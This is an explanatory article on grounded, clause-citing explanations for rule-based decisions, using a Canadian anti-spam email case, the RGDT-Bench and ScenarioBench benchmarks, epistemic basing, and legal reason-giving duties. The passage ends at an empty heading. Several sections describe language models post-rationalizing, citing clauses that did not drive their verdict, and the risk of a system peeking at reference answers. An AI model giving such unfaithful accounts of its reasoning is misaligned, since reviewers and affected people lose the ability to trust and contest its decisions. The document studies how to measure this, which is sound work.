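# Grounded explanations for rule-based decisions: citing only retrieved clauses, and how this is measured

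## Rule-based decisions, retrieved clauses and traces

A rule-based decision applies written rules to the facts of a case and ends in one of a fixed set of outcomes, such as "approve" or "reject". Benefit offices, contract reviewers and compliance departments routinely make such decisions, and software can too. A clause is one identifiable provision of a law, policy or contract, stored in a rule database under its own ID. A grounded explanation names the clauses behind a decision and includes only clauses that the system retrieved from the database. An evaluator scores the explanation against that same database.

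*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides the input to a rule-based decision into a question, a set of facts and a set of rules in ordinary language. The rules set conditions, which are propositions about the case. For each condition, the decision-maker looks for evidence among the facts and judges whether it supports the condition, contradicts it or leaves it open. The decision-maker then combines these judgments as the rules prescribe, including any exceptions. Much of the difficulty is in matching facts to clauses, because the facts are often incomplete and are rarely worded like the clauses.

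A bare verdict gives a reviewer little to check. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with two explanations for correctly rejecting the same claim. One cites a missed deadline, although the claimant has a valid waiver of that deadline. The other acknowledges the waiver and rejects the claim for lack of coverage. A claimant who receives the first explanation will reasonably appeal, citing the waiver. Worse, a system that overlooks waivers will eventually reject a claim from someone who has both a waiver and coverage, and a reviewer who sees only correct verdicts will have no warning.

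Clause citations also let an outsider contest a decision. In *ScenarioBench*, a small benchmark for compliance systems, Atf and Lewis (2025) argue that reviewers in regulated work must verify which clauses justify a decision and whether the system retrieved them. If the citations come from a database the reviewer can open, the reviewer can look up each clause and point out any that doesn't support the decision.

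### A marketing email without an unsubscribe link

Atf and Lewis use a promotional email as their worked case. Its subject line is "Upgrade today!", its footer has no unsubscribe link, and the case file lists the recipient's consent as "none". The system must choose one of four outcomes: allow, block, safe-rewrite (revise the message before sending) or escalate. The benchmark's expected answer is safe-rewrite. The email and the rule database are synthetic but modeled on real law.

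That law is the Government of Canada's *An Act to promote the efficiency and adaptability of the Canadian economy* (2010), better known as Canada's Anti-Spam Legislation, or CASL. Section 6 governs commercial electronic messages. Under the Government of Canada's definition, a message is commercial if it is reasonable to conclude from its content, links or contact details that one of its purposes is to encourage commercial activity. An email urging customers to buy an upgrade meets this definition.

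Anyone who sends such a message has three main duties. The first is to have the recipient's express or implied consent, which a sender who claims it must prove. The second is to identify in the message the sender and any other person on whose behalf the sender acts, and to give contact information that stays valid for at least 60 days. According to an information bulletin from the CRTC (2012), the telecommunications commission that enforces the Act, this includes a valid mailing address, which may be a postal box.

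The promotional email visibly breaks the third duty, which is to include an unsubscribe mechanism in every message. Under section 11 of the Government of Canada's Act, the mechanism must be free for the recipient, work through the same electronic means as the message where practicable, and offer an address or web link that stays valid for 60 days. The sender then has at most 10 business days to act on a request. Regulations from the CRTC (2012) also require the mechanism to be prominent and easy to use. The CRTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about Canada’s Anti-Spam Legislation*, which is staff guidance and does not bind the commission, gives the example of a non-compliant six-step route that sends the user through a page of links and a login before any chance to opt out. The maximum penalty per violation is $1 million for an individual and $10 million for a business.

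Some exceptions exclude a message from section 6 entirely, such as the one for messages between people with a personal or family relationship. The Government of Canada's *Electronic Commerce Protection Regulations* (2013) also fully exclude several other kinds of message, including replies to a recipient's own inquiry and fundraising messages from registered charities. Other exceptions remove only the consent requirement. A message that solely confirms a transaction the recipient already agreed to, or solely gives warranty or recall information about a product the recipient bought, needs no consent but still needs identification and an unsubscribe mechanism. The same is true of a first message that follows a personal referral. A clause about transactional messages therefore cannot excuse a missing unsubscribe link, even if the clause looks relevant.

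Leaving out the finer points, the decision logic fits on one line:

*may send = outside section 6, or [(consent, or exempt from consent) and identification and unsubscribe mechanism]*

For the "Upgrade today!" email, nothing in the file suggests an exclusion or a consent exemption. Consent and the unsubscribe mechanism are both missing, so the email can't be sent as it stands.

It is less clear whether a rewrite can make the email lawful. Adding a link fixes the last term in the bracket but leaves consent at "none", so the revised email would still be unlawful under the text of the Act. The sender could not email the recipient to ask for consent either, because that request would itself count as a commercial message. Safe-rewrite is therefore doubtful as legal advice, although it is the correct answer in the benchmark's key.

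### How a system finds and applies clauses

Many systems that decide such cases use a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next words and can therefore answer questions. Training gives it a lot of information but no reliable record of where that information came from. It can cite a clause number that does not exist, or give the wrong content for a real one. Lecture slides from Stanford University (2026) define hallucination as a response that is not faithful to the facts of the world, and cite a 2024 finding by Dahl and colleagues that language models hallucinated up to 88% of the time in the legal domain. The models behind that figure are now well out of date. Atf and Lewis use "hallucination" more narrowly, for citations outside the evaluator's list of relevant clauses.

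Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is a common remedy. The system searches a collection for documents relevant to the question, then passes both the question and the documents to the language model, which writes the answer. An operator can update the collection without retraining the model, and the model can cite the retrieved documents.

The search itself usually works in one of two ways, or combines them. Keyword search looks for words that the query and the clause share, and gives rare words more weight. In the basic form that Zhang (2025), in *BM25, Probabilistic Model*, teaches, each query word contributes

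*(times the word occurs in the document) × log(number of documents ÷ number of documents containing the word)*

and the document's score is the sum. Take a database of 1,000 clauses in which "message" occurs in 500 and "unsubscribe" in 10. With natural logarithms, one occurrence of "message" adds about 0.7 to a clause's score and one occurrence of "unsubscribe" about 4.6. BM25, the standard keyword method, for which Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, are the usual reference, refines this sum. Each further repetition of a word counts for less, and an adjustment for length keeps long documents from winning merely because they contain more words.

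Keyword search can retrieve a clause that shares words with a message but does not apply to it. For example, CASL exempts messages from its consent requirement if they solely deliver a product the recipient already has a right to, "including product updates or upgrades". If the database held the Act's own text, a search that ignores plural endings could rank this exemption high for an email headed "Upgrade today!". The exemption does not apply because the email advertises an upgrade for sale and does not deliver one.

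Vector search compares meaning instead. A separate model turns each clause and each query into a list of numbers called an embedding (384 numbers in Atf and Lewis's design), and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then ranks clauses by how closely their lists point in the same direction as the query's. A query about letting readers opt out can match the unsubscribe clause even if the two share no words. Hybrid search adds the keyword and vector scores. Atf and Lewis give vector similarity a weight of 0.6 and the keyword score, rescaled to be comparable, a weight of 0.4, so a clause with 0.9 on the first and 0.2 on the second scores 0.62.

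Whatever the method, the system keeps only the k highest-scoring clauses, called the "top-k". Atf and Lewis set k to 10, so those ten clauses are the retrieved set. The clause ranked eleventh is still in the database and may be the one that settles the case, but it does not count as retrieved for the purposes of grounding.

Either a language model or a rule engine can then turn the clauses and facts into a decision. A language model reads the clauses as text and writes a verdict with reasons. A rule engine executes rules that a programmer has written as formal logic, and it returns the same result every time for the same input. Atf and Lewis use a rule engine to reach the verdict from the facts of the email and the retrieved clauses. The choice affects how far a reviewer can trust the explanation, because a programmer can inspect which rules an engine executed, whereas a language model can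 write a plausible reason that did not affect its answer.

The explanation is a trace, an ordered list of the clauses the system cites, each with its role. For the email, a trace might list the unsubscribe clause as "violated" and the transactional exception as "not applicable".

Two measures from search evaluation also apply to traces. Precision is the share of returned items that belong in the trace, and recall is the share of items belonging in the trace that the system returned. If an evaluator judges that a decision needs three supporting clauses, and a system cites four clauses that include two of those three, its precision is 2/4 and its recall is 2/3. The two measures need to be read together, because a system can reach 100% recall by citing the whole database, with very low precision, and can often reach perfect precision by citing only one clause that is clearly needed.

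### Four questions about one verdict

A reviewer who receives a decision with a trace can ask four separate questions.

1. Is the decision right?
2. Did the system retrieve the clauses it cites?
3. Do those clauses justify the decision?
4. Did those clauses drive the decision?

A correct verdict can cite only retrieved clauses and still be explained wrongly. In an invented variant of the promotional email example, the recipient has given express consent and the email fully identifies its sender. The missing unsubscribe link is now the only fault, so safe-rewrite is clearly right. A language model with retrieval returns "safe-rewrite" and cites the identification clause as violated and the transactional exception as not applicable. Both were among its top ten retrieved clauses. So was the unsubscribe clause, but the model didn't cite it.

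The decision is right. The citations also pass the second question, which a short program can settle by comparing two lists of IDs.

The verdict fails on the third question. The email identifies its sender, so it does not violate the identification clause, and the absence of a transactional exception cannot by itself require a rewrite. A marketing team that followed this explanation would add a sender's name that was already there and send the email again, still without the link.

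Reading alone cannot answer the fourth question. A tester has to change something and run the case again, for instance after deleting the identification clause from the retrieved set. If the model still returns "safe-rewrite", it did not need that clause to reach its decision. It may have relied on the unsubscribe clause, which it read but did not cite, or on what it learned in training about marketing emails, and one deletion cannot show which.

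Small changes to the example would give other combinations of passes and failures. If the model had misread the footer and actually based its decision on the identification clause, the citation would pass the fourth question but fail the third. If the search had ranked the unsubscribe clause eleventh and the model had cited it from memory, the citation would justify the decision but break the grounding rule, which requires every clause in the trace to be in the retrieved set.

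The hardest case to notice is a correct verdict that cites a retrieved, fully appropriate clause the model didn't use to reach it. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes how this happens through post-rationalization, in which the model writes the answer first and then cites whatever passage looks close enough.

The last three questions correspond closely to a definition from research on question answering. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful if the cited document is among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. They observe that most earlier evaluation checked only for support. In their example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that sentence. The model may have taken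 the answer from the document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then found a document that agreed. The output is identical in both cases, so they conclude that a test of faithfulness must examine the process behind the citation as well as the citation itself.

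## Being right and being justified

In Plato's *Meno*, as Rebus Community's *Epistemic Justification* recounts, Socrates asks what a true belief needs, besides being true, to count as knowledge. Truth alone is not enough, because people can reach a true belief by luck. In an example of Bertrand Russell's, someone reads the time from a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to be right. The belief is true, but the same method will give the wrong time a minute later.

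### Having a reason and using it

A person can have good evidence for a belief and still hold it for a bad reason. Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, describes two jurors who follow the same murder trial closely. Both hear strong evidence that the defendant is guilty, and both correctly conclude that he is. Only Miss Knowit knows he is guilty, because she bases her conclusion on the evidence, while Miss Not bases hers on his looking suspicious.

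A person has *propositional justification* for a claim if she has good enough reasons to believe it, whether or not she uses them. Her belief has *doxastic justification* if she also properly bases it on those reasons. Both jurors have propositional justification for believing that the defendant is guilty, but only Miss Knowit's belief is doxastically justified, because Miss Not's lacks the right *basing relation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines this as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it.

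The distinction also applies to software, whether or not programs have beliefs. A retrieved clause is available to the model, as trial evidence is to a juror, but it may not have produced the decision. If the judge asked for written reasons, Miss Not could copy out the trial evidence, and her page would look just like Miss Knowit's. Similarly, when a language model post-rationalizes, its explanation looks like one that cites the clauses behind the decision.

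Most accounts of basing say that the reason must cause the belief, but not every cause is a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Alvin Plantinga's example of a man who is so rattled at seeing Sylvia that he drops his tea and scalds his leg. Seeing Sylvia helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not part of his evidence. Similarly, deleting a clause might change a model's verdict merely because the remaining clauses move up the page.

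The opposite complication is overdetermination, in which two causes are each enough on their own to produce the result. If an email breaks two clauses, a system that used both may still return the same verdict after a tester deletes either one.

Some philosophers doubt that a reason has to cause the belief it justifies. Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer who believes, purely because of a card reading, that his client is innocent of one murder. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that shows the client is innocent, and he recognizes that it does. But his emotions are so strong that only his faith in the cards sustains the belief. Lehrer held that the lawyer can still know his client is innocent. Alvin Goldman replied that if the cards alone sustain the belief, the lawyer neither knows that his client is innocent nor is justified in believing it.

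On Lehrer's view, a sound citation found after the verdict might be good enough. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists another account, on which the basis of a belief depends on what the person would say in its defense if asked. That would make a model's own list of citations strong evidence of its basis. Silva, in *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?*, challenges the basing requirement itself. Whichever view of knowledge is right, a reviewer who wants to predict the next verdict needs the causal account, because a clause that played no part in this decision doesn't help predict what the system will do when that clause stops applying.

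Turri mainly argues that using the right reasons is not enough to justify a belief, because a person can use them badly. In his example, Mr. Ponens and Mr. Lacy both know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play the Pistons. Both infer from these premises that the Spurs will win. Ponens makes the ordinary inference. Lacy follows a rule by which any two premises prove any conclusion, so his belief is unjustified, although it is true and he drew it from good reasons.

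A compliance system could make Lacy's mistake by returning "safe-rewrite" whenever it retrieves a clause containing "must". For an email without an unsubscribe link, it could retrieve the right clause, cite it, depend on it and reach the right verdict. It would then satisfy all four of the reviewer's questions about that email. But it would also wrongly return "safe-rewrite" for the next email, which has a working unsubscribe link.

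### Right and wrong decisions, sound and unsound grounds

The table shows the possible combinations of decision and grounds for the variant of the promotional email whose only fault is the missing unsubscribe link. The right decision for this email is safe-rewrite. Grounds are sound if the clauses, as they stand in the database, apply to the facts and lead to the decision.

| | Sound grounds | Unsound grounds |
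|---|---|---|
| **Right decision** | Safe-rewrite, because the unsubscribe clause requires a link and the email has none | Safe-rewrite, because the email fails to identify its sender (it does identify the sender) |
| **Wrong decision** | Allow, because the email satisfies every clause in a database that predates the unsubscribe duty | Allow, because the email falls under the exception for transactional messages (it advertises an upgrade for sale) |

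A system can pass many tests while making the right decisions on unsound grounds. Suppose a company has two email templates. The old one has the sender's address at the top and no unsubscribe link, while the new one has both the address and a link in the footer. A system misreads the identification clause as requiring an address in the footer, and never checks for a link. On 100 test emails, 60 from the old template and 40 from the new, it sends back the 60, allows the 40 and scores 100%.

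Then a designer moves the old template's address to the footer and still adds no link. On the next 100 emails, in the same proportions, the system allows everything and is right on only 40. A system that checks for the link scores 100% both times. The two systems gave the same verdicts in the first test, but a reviewer who read the first system's reasons would have found that it cited 60 emails for a violation they did not contain.

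This collapse happens only if the system actually based its decisions on the wrong clause. If it had based them on the missing link and only cited the wrong clause, its verdicts would have stayed right, but its explanations would have harmed the people who acted on them.

A wrong decision on sound grounds needs a different fix. Suppose the unsubscribe duty took effect on July 1 and the operator last updated the database in June. The system checks the email against every clause it has, finds no violation and allows it. The decision is wrong under current law, but the operator should update the database rather than change the reasoning. An evaluator who scores against the same June database will mark the decision as correct.

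The verdict on the grounds would change if the system had retrieved a notice of the new duty and ignored it. Turri discusses a similar case from Ram Neta, in which a person relies on conclusive reasons but unreasonably ignores relevant counterevidence. One response is to distinguish provisional justification from justification all things considered. The June clauses would provisionally support "allow", but the notice would defeat that support.

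A decision can also be well grounded but right only by luck. Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) made this problem famous with examples of justified beliefs that are true only by coincidence. If a legislature repeals the unsubscribe clause and enacts the same duty elsewhere, a system with the old database will still cite the repealed clause and return "safe-rewrite", which is right only because the new law happens to agree with the old one.

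### Toulmin's warrant

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin separated the parts of an everyday argument in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his best-known example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, and the data are that Harry was born in Bermuda. The *warrant* is the general statement that permits the step from the data to the claim, here that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. The *backing* is what supports the warrant, in this case the nationality statutes. A *rebuttal* is a circumstance in which the step fails, for instance if both of Harry's parents were aliens.

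For the email, the data is the missing unsubscribe link, and the claim is "this email may not go out as it stands". The warrant is that a commercial message without an unsubscribe mechanism may not be sent. The Act is the backing, and an exclusion from section 6 would be a rebuttal. A trace that lists only clause IDs points to the backing and leaves the reader to work out the rest.

Zhao and colleagues take the word "warrant" from Toulmin but use it more broadly, for all the stated support that connects rules and evidence to a decision. This includes the judgment on each required condition and the evidence for it. A warrant can be incomplete even if every step in it is correct, as when an explanation proves that the link is missing but doesn't address whether the message is exempt.

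### What expert systems could explain

Builders of expert systems, programs that encoded specialists' knowledge as rules, faced the problem of missing backing in the 1970s. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford, used several hundred if-then rules to identify likely bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. When MYCIN asked for a fact about the patient, a doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply and the conclusion that rule would support. Typing WHY again displayed the goal for which MYCIN needed that conclusion. The command HOW displayed the rules MYCIN had used to reach a conclusion.

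MYCIN displayed the rules it actually executed, but it gave doctors no reason to accept them. William Clancey, who later built a teaching program on MYCIN's rules, discussed one that advised against tetracycline for children under eight. The rule exists because tetracycline can permanently stain developing teeth, but it mentions only the age and the drug. A student who asked WHY would see the rule but not the reason for it, and so could not judge when a doctor might reasonably break it.

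William Swartout generalized the objection in his 1983 paper on XPLAIN, a system for building programs that could explain themselves. He worked with a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. The program could report that it had reduced a dose because the patient's calcium was high, but not that high calcium makes dangerous heart rhythms more likely. The programmer had used that knowledge to write the rule but left it out of the program because the program ran without it. XPLAIN instead generated the advisory program from medical facts and principles of treatment, and recorded the derivation so that it could explain each rule.

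Swartout's objection applies differently to law. A medical rule is justified only as far as the facts support it, whereas a statutory clause binds a sender because the legislature enacted it, even if the sender disagrees with it. But a programmer who writes "reject if the footer contains no link" has interpreted the clause, and a list of executed rules doesn't justify that interpretation. The rule would accept the CRTC's example of a six-step route through a login page, since the footer contains a link. Someone has to explain why the rule is a fair reading of a duty to make unsubscribing easy.

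### Two legal duties to give the real reason

American law judges some decisions by the reasons the decision-maker gave, even where the outcome might be defensible. The leading case on government agencies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the Commission was considering plans to reorganize a utility holding company, the company's officers, directors and controlling stockholders bought 12,407 of its preferred shares, about 8% of the total. The Commission found no fraud or concealment, but it refused to let these shares convert into stock of the new company and required the buyers to give them up at cost plus 4% interest.

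The Commission said it was applying principles that courts had already established for people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found that the courts had established no such ban on managers buying stock. The Commission's lawyers then defended the order by citing the agency's long experience with reorganizations. The Court accepted that the Commission had broad power to act against abuses by managers, but the Commission had not based its order on that power. The Court judged the order by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done", and sent the case back.

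The Court held the agency to the grounds in its record and did not investigate what had motivated the individual commissioners. This rule stops an agency's lawyers from supplying a better reason afterwards. A compliance department could adopt the same rule for its software by judging each decision on the trace saved with it and rejecting any citation added after a complaint.

Lenders face a more direct demand for the actual reason. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific principal reasons or explain how to ask for them. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). A lender therefore cannot comply by naming a factor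 that could have justified the refusal but that it did not consider.

ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) describes a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a strong credit score, stable employment and enough income, because it could not tell whether the income would continue. The bank asked whether it could write "insufficient income" or "immigration status" on the notice. The journal said it could use neither, because neither was the actual reason, and suggested wording such as "unable to determine continuation or stability of income".

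The duty has survived the withdrawal of federal guidance on it. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that use AI or complex credit models that they could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons were inaccurate. The agency withdrew that circular on May 12, 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The notice withdrew 67 documents and did not dispute the content of any, as NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out. Withdrawing guidance also could not remove the duty, which the circular, as reproduced by Justia (2024), traces to the Act and Regulation B.

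The agency then amended Regulation B itself, effective July 21, 2026. The core changes listed in National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programs, but not the notice of reasons. The changes are being challenged in court, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026). Cohen's *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*, written after the changes took effect, still describes a duty to name the actual reason and notes that a lender cannot merely report that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

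A lender can satisfy this duty without describing how or why a factor counted against the applicant, according to CFPB's *Innovation spotlight providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models*. An applicant may therefore learn what drove the refusal without learning why it is a good ground for refusing anyone. Under *Chenery*, by contrast, a court examines whether the agency's stated grounds support its order, and takes the agency's record as the account of what drove the order.

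### Whether accuracy is enough

There is a serious case for caring only about outcomes. In the *Meno*, Socrates observes that a guide who has only a true opinion about the road to Larissa gets travelers there as well as one who knows the way. Courts often take this view too. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, notes that the Supreme Court regularly upholds legislation on grounds that Congress did not state, and that an appeals court may affirm a lower court that gave the wrong reasons.

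Justice Black, dissenting in *Chenery*, thought the Commission's reasons were clear enough and its rule was a good one. He complained that the majority was sending the case back to have the opinion reworded, and that demands for detailed findings could bog agencies down in minor details. Later events partly supported him. Casebriefs' *SEC v. Chenery Corp* recounts that the Commission reconsidered and reached the same result. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeals court that had ruled against the Commission, so the shareholders gained only a better explanation.

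But the rule for lower courts supports the outcome view less than it first appears to, because it depends on a competent reviewer examining the case again and finding a reason that works. In *Chenery* the Court explained that sending a case back would be wasteful if the appeals court can itself supply the correct ground. Similarly, a compliance officer who rereads every email can correct a wrong citation and keep the verdict, but a company that sends thousands of emails based only on the system's verdicts has nobody to do this.

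The guide to Larissa is also reliable only while the road stays the same. Accuracy on past cases is good evidence about future ones if the new cases resemble the old, and the two email templates show how small a change can matter. Measuring accuracy also requires a trustworthy answer key. The key's answer for the original "Upgrade today!" email is doubtful because consent is missing. Checking the email against each clause reveals this problem, but comparing verdicts with the key would not.

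Some experimental evidence suggests that attention to grounds can also improve outcomes. Zhao and colleagues trained one scoring model to recognize complete warrants and compared it with two trained on whether the final answer was right. Each scorer picked the response it rated best from several candidates for the same case. The scorer trained on warrants picked responses with more complete warrants, on average, at every number of candidates above one. Its picks were also more often correct at most of those numbers, but not all, even though the other two scorers had been trained to recognize correct answers.

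## How an explanation is tied to the database it is scored against

A program can check whether a system retrieved the clauses it cites, but only if the system records its searches and the evaluator uses the same clause IDs. Atf and Lewis designed ScenarioBench to meet both conditions.

The benchmark illustrates well how to tie an explanation to a database, but it is weak evidence of how a language model would behave under the same requirement, because a rule engine makes the decisions and the clauses are synthetic.

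### From scenario file to log

Each test starts from a scenario file, a plain-text file with named fields. The promotional email's file has the ID CASL-EMAIL-UNSUB-003. Its fields give the channel, the recipient's consent state, and the email's subject line, body and footer. A final block holds the reference answers.

The file supplies some conclusions that the system would otherwise have to reach itself. Its footer field reads "(no unsubscribe)", whereas software that handles real email would have to read the actual footer and work out whether it lets the reader opt out.

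The clauses are in two stores. One is a database that programs query in SQL, the standard database language, and it holds the clause texts for searching. The other holds the clauses in Prolog, a programming language in which a programmer writes facts and rules as logical statements and the computer works out what follows. An unsubscribe rule in Prolog might look like this (the code is an illustration, not the benchmark's own):

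`violated(unsub_001, M) :- commercial(M), \+ has_unsubscribe(M).`

The symbol `:-` means "if" and `\+` means "not", so message M violates the clause if it is commercial and has no unsubscribe mechanism. Each clause in the database shares an ID with exactly one Prolog rule, and a validation program checks that the IDs agree. A compiler turns the scenario's fields into Prolog facts so that the engine can apply the rules to them.

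The system then runs a keyword or hybrid search of the database and keeps at most ten clauses. Atf and Lewis tested the search indexes with 16 queries, each of which was itself the clause the search should find. The vector index ranked the right clause first for all 16 queries, and the keyword index ranked it first for nine and second for seven. This is an easy test because a clause shares all its words with itself, while a marketing email shares far fewer with the unsubscribe clause.

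A separate component writes an SQL query by filling in a template, such as one that selects every clause on a given topic. If the query fails or returns nothing, the component can try another template.

The rule engine decides from the scenario's facts and the retrieved clauses, so a poor search can change the verdict as well as the explanation. For example, if the search does not find an exception, the engine may fail to apply it.

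The system also returns a trace. Atf and Lewis define three roles for its clauses (applies, exception and precedence), but their worked example also uses "violated" and "not applicable". A validator that accepted only the three defined roles would reject the benchmark's own reference trace.

Finally, the system logs the decision, the trace, the ID and rank of every retrieved clause, the search method, k, the SQL query and the time taken. It also logs the versions of the rules, indexes and database, so a reviewer can see which edition of the clauses the system used.

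The system may revise its work up to twice, within a time limit. Small programs read the log and adjust the settings, for instance by raising k, switching to hybrid search or adding retrieved clauses to the trace. Atf and Lewis call this "reflection", though no language model reviews its own answer.

### The two conditions

The first condition is the grounding rule. Write the trace as *(c₁, r₁), …, (cₙ, rₙ)*, where each *c* is a clause ID and each *r* is its role, and let *Rₖ* be the set of clauses that the search returned. The rule is then

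*{c₁, …, cₙ} ⊆ Rₖ*

or, in the notation of Atf and Lewis, trace ⊆ retrieved@k. It blocks invented clause IDs and real clauses that the system cites from memory.

A trace can satisfy the rule without explaining anything. An empty trace passes because the empty set is a subset of every set, and a trace of irrelevant clauses passes if the search returned them. The rule also weakens as k grows relative to the database. If the 16 clauses in the index check were the whole database, a full top ten would include more than half of it, and a system citing clauses at random would often stay within the retrieved set.

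The second condition, "no-peek", bars the system from the reference answers while it works on a case. Let *x* be the visible part of the scenario, *D* the database, *s* the system's settings and *G* the reference answers. The system's output must be a function *f(x, D, s)*, not of *G*. To test this, one can replace *G* with false answers and run the case again. If the decision or the trace changes, the system has had access to *G*. The precaution is worthwhile because the email and its reference answers are in the same file, and a careless programmer could easily pass the whole file to the system.

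Both conditions are needed. A system that could read the reference trace could search for the clauses in it by ID and then cite them, which would satisfy the grounding rule. Hiding the reference answers doesn't stop a system from inventing a clause.

No-peek applies only while the system is running, so a developer could still study the answers to all 16 scenarios and write rules to fit them. The reflection loop stops when a further cycle brings too little improvement. Measuring that improvement against the reference trace would leak information about the answers, so the loop has to use signals from the log instead, such as how many retrieved clauses the generated trace leaves out.

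### The email's reference answers

The reference trace for safe-rewrite contains three clauses. The table lists them with the closest provisions of the Government of Canada's actual Act.

| Clause ID | Role | Meaning | Closest provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASL-IDENT-001 | applies | The email must identify its sender | Section 6(2)(a) and (b) |
| CASL-UNSUB-001 | violated | The email has no unsubscribe mechanism | Sections 6(2)(c) and 11 |
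| CASL-TRX-EXCEPT-001 | not applicable | The email is not a transactional message | Section 6(6)(b) |

No consent clause appears, although the file gives the recipient's consent as "none" and the real transactional exception lifts only the consent requirement.

The trace belongs to a reference package that the evaluator keeps hidden. The package also contains the decision, a wider set of governing clauses that includes relevant exceptions and precedence rules, and an SQL query that selects clauses for the case. It may include a ranking of clauses for scoring the search. A reference rule engine derives the answers from the same synthetic clauses.

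Atf and Lewis print an abridged log of a demonstration run on this email. The system returns safe-rewrite and cites UNSUB as violated and TRX-EXCEPT as not applicable. The list of retrieved clauses contains only those two, so the trace satisfies the grounding rule. But the trace includes only two of the three reference clauses, because it omits IDENT.

According to the paper, the component that builds the trace is at fault because it often omits IDENT even when the search has found it. The paper proposes a small program that adds IDENT, with the role "applies", whenever it is in the retrieved set but not in the trace. This would not help in the printed run, because IDENT is missing from the list of retrieved clauses and adding it would break the grounding rule. The search would have to find it first.

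The proposed repair would also make the trace unreliable as a record of the rules the engine executed, because it would add a citation after the decision without checking whether the engine had used the clause.

In another version of the example, the system first returns "block" because it treats the missing link as fatal. After it raises k and retrieves more clauses, it returns "safe-rewrite" with a complete trace.

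### Comparing queries by the clauses they return

The reference package's SQL query for the email is:

`SELECT id FROM clauses WHERE domain='CASL' AND topic IN ('ident','unsubscribe');`

A system could replace the last condition with `(topic='unsubscribe' OR topic='ident')` and select the same clauses, but its query would be marked wrong if only the query texts were compared. Atf and Lewis instead test for *result-set equivalence* by running both queries, sorting the clause IDs that each returns and comparing the lists. Row order does not matter, but a query that returns a clause twice does not match one that returns it once.

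Researchers who evaluate text-to-SQL systems, which translate ordinary questions into database queries, have long faced the same choice between comparing the text of queries and comparing their results. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, call comparing text too strict and comparing results on a single database too loose. Ideally, two queries would count as equivalent only if they gave the same result on every possible database, but no general procedure can decide this.

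One study tested how often a single database fails to reveal that two queries differ. It made small changes to the reference queries in Spider, a widely used benchmark, producing an average of 94 variants per query. On a single database, about 5% of the variants returned the same result as the original query. With a thousand randomly generated databases, more than 99% of the variants returned a different result on at least one.

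The problem also affects published scores. In *SpotIt*, Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) took ten systems' queries that had passed the official test of another benchmark, BIRD, and searched for small databases on which their results would differ from those of the reference queries. The top system's accuracy fell from 71.32% to 57.82%.

That fall overstates the system's errors, because many of the reference queries were wrong. For a question about the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein, the reference query excluded results marked "-" but, because of a logic error, not those marked "+-". On BIRD's test database, it still returned the same birth date as a generated query that excluded both. In a random sample of 50 disagreements involving the top system, the generated query was the main cause in only 26%.

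Equal results on one database are more useful for a grounded explanation than for text-to-SQL in general, because the reviewer needs to know which clauses the query selected from this database. Two queries that return the same IDs have selected the same clauses, but they may return different IDs when the database changes. Suppose one query selects the topic "unsubscribe" and another selects CASL-UNSUB-001 by its ID. They return the same result while that is the only clause on the topic. If the operator adds a second unsubscribe clause for text messages, only the first query finds it.

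Empty results need a separate rule. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) points out that many different queries return nothing on a sparsely filled database, so a wrong query can match the reference by accident. Atf and Lewis give no credit for an empty result if the reference decision implies that some clause supports it. The rule matters only when the reference query also returns nothing, since otherwise the results would differ. Zhong and colleagues found such a reference query in Spider, which selected cities with populations "between 160000 and 90000", a condition that no city can meet.

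A correct SQL query does not guarantee a complete trace. In the email demonstration, the system's query matched the reference result, which should include the identification clause, IDENT, because the query selects the topic "ident". But under the grounding rule, the system may cite only clauses returned by the keyword or hybrid search, so it could have found IDENT through SQL and still been forbidden to cite it.

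### What a shared database makes possible

A shared database also narrows disputes, because a reviewer can look up any cited clause. If a trace lists CASL-UNSUB-001 as violated and the marketing team points to an unsubscribe link that the system missed, everyone is reading the same clause and only has to settle the facts of the email. If the system cited laws from memory, the team would first have to find out which law and version it meant.

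The grounding check also works outside a benchmark. It needs only the trace and the list of retrieved clauses, so a company can run it on every email it reviews. Comparing SQL results is much harder in live use because, as *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) notes, a new request has no reference query.

A drawback of the grounding rule is that a system gets no credit for correct citations to clauses missing from its database. For example, a system that correctly cites section 11 of the actual Act breaks the rule if the database has no entry for section 11.

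### What a shared database cannot reveal

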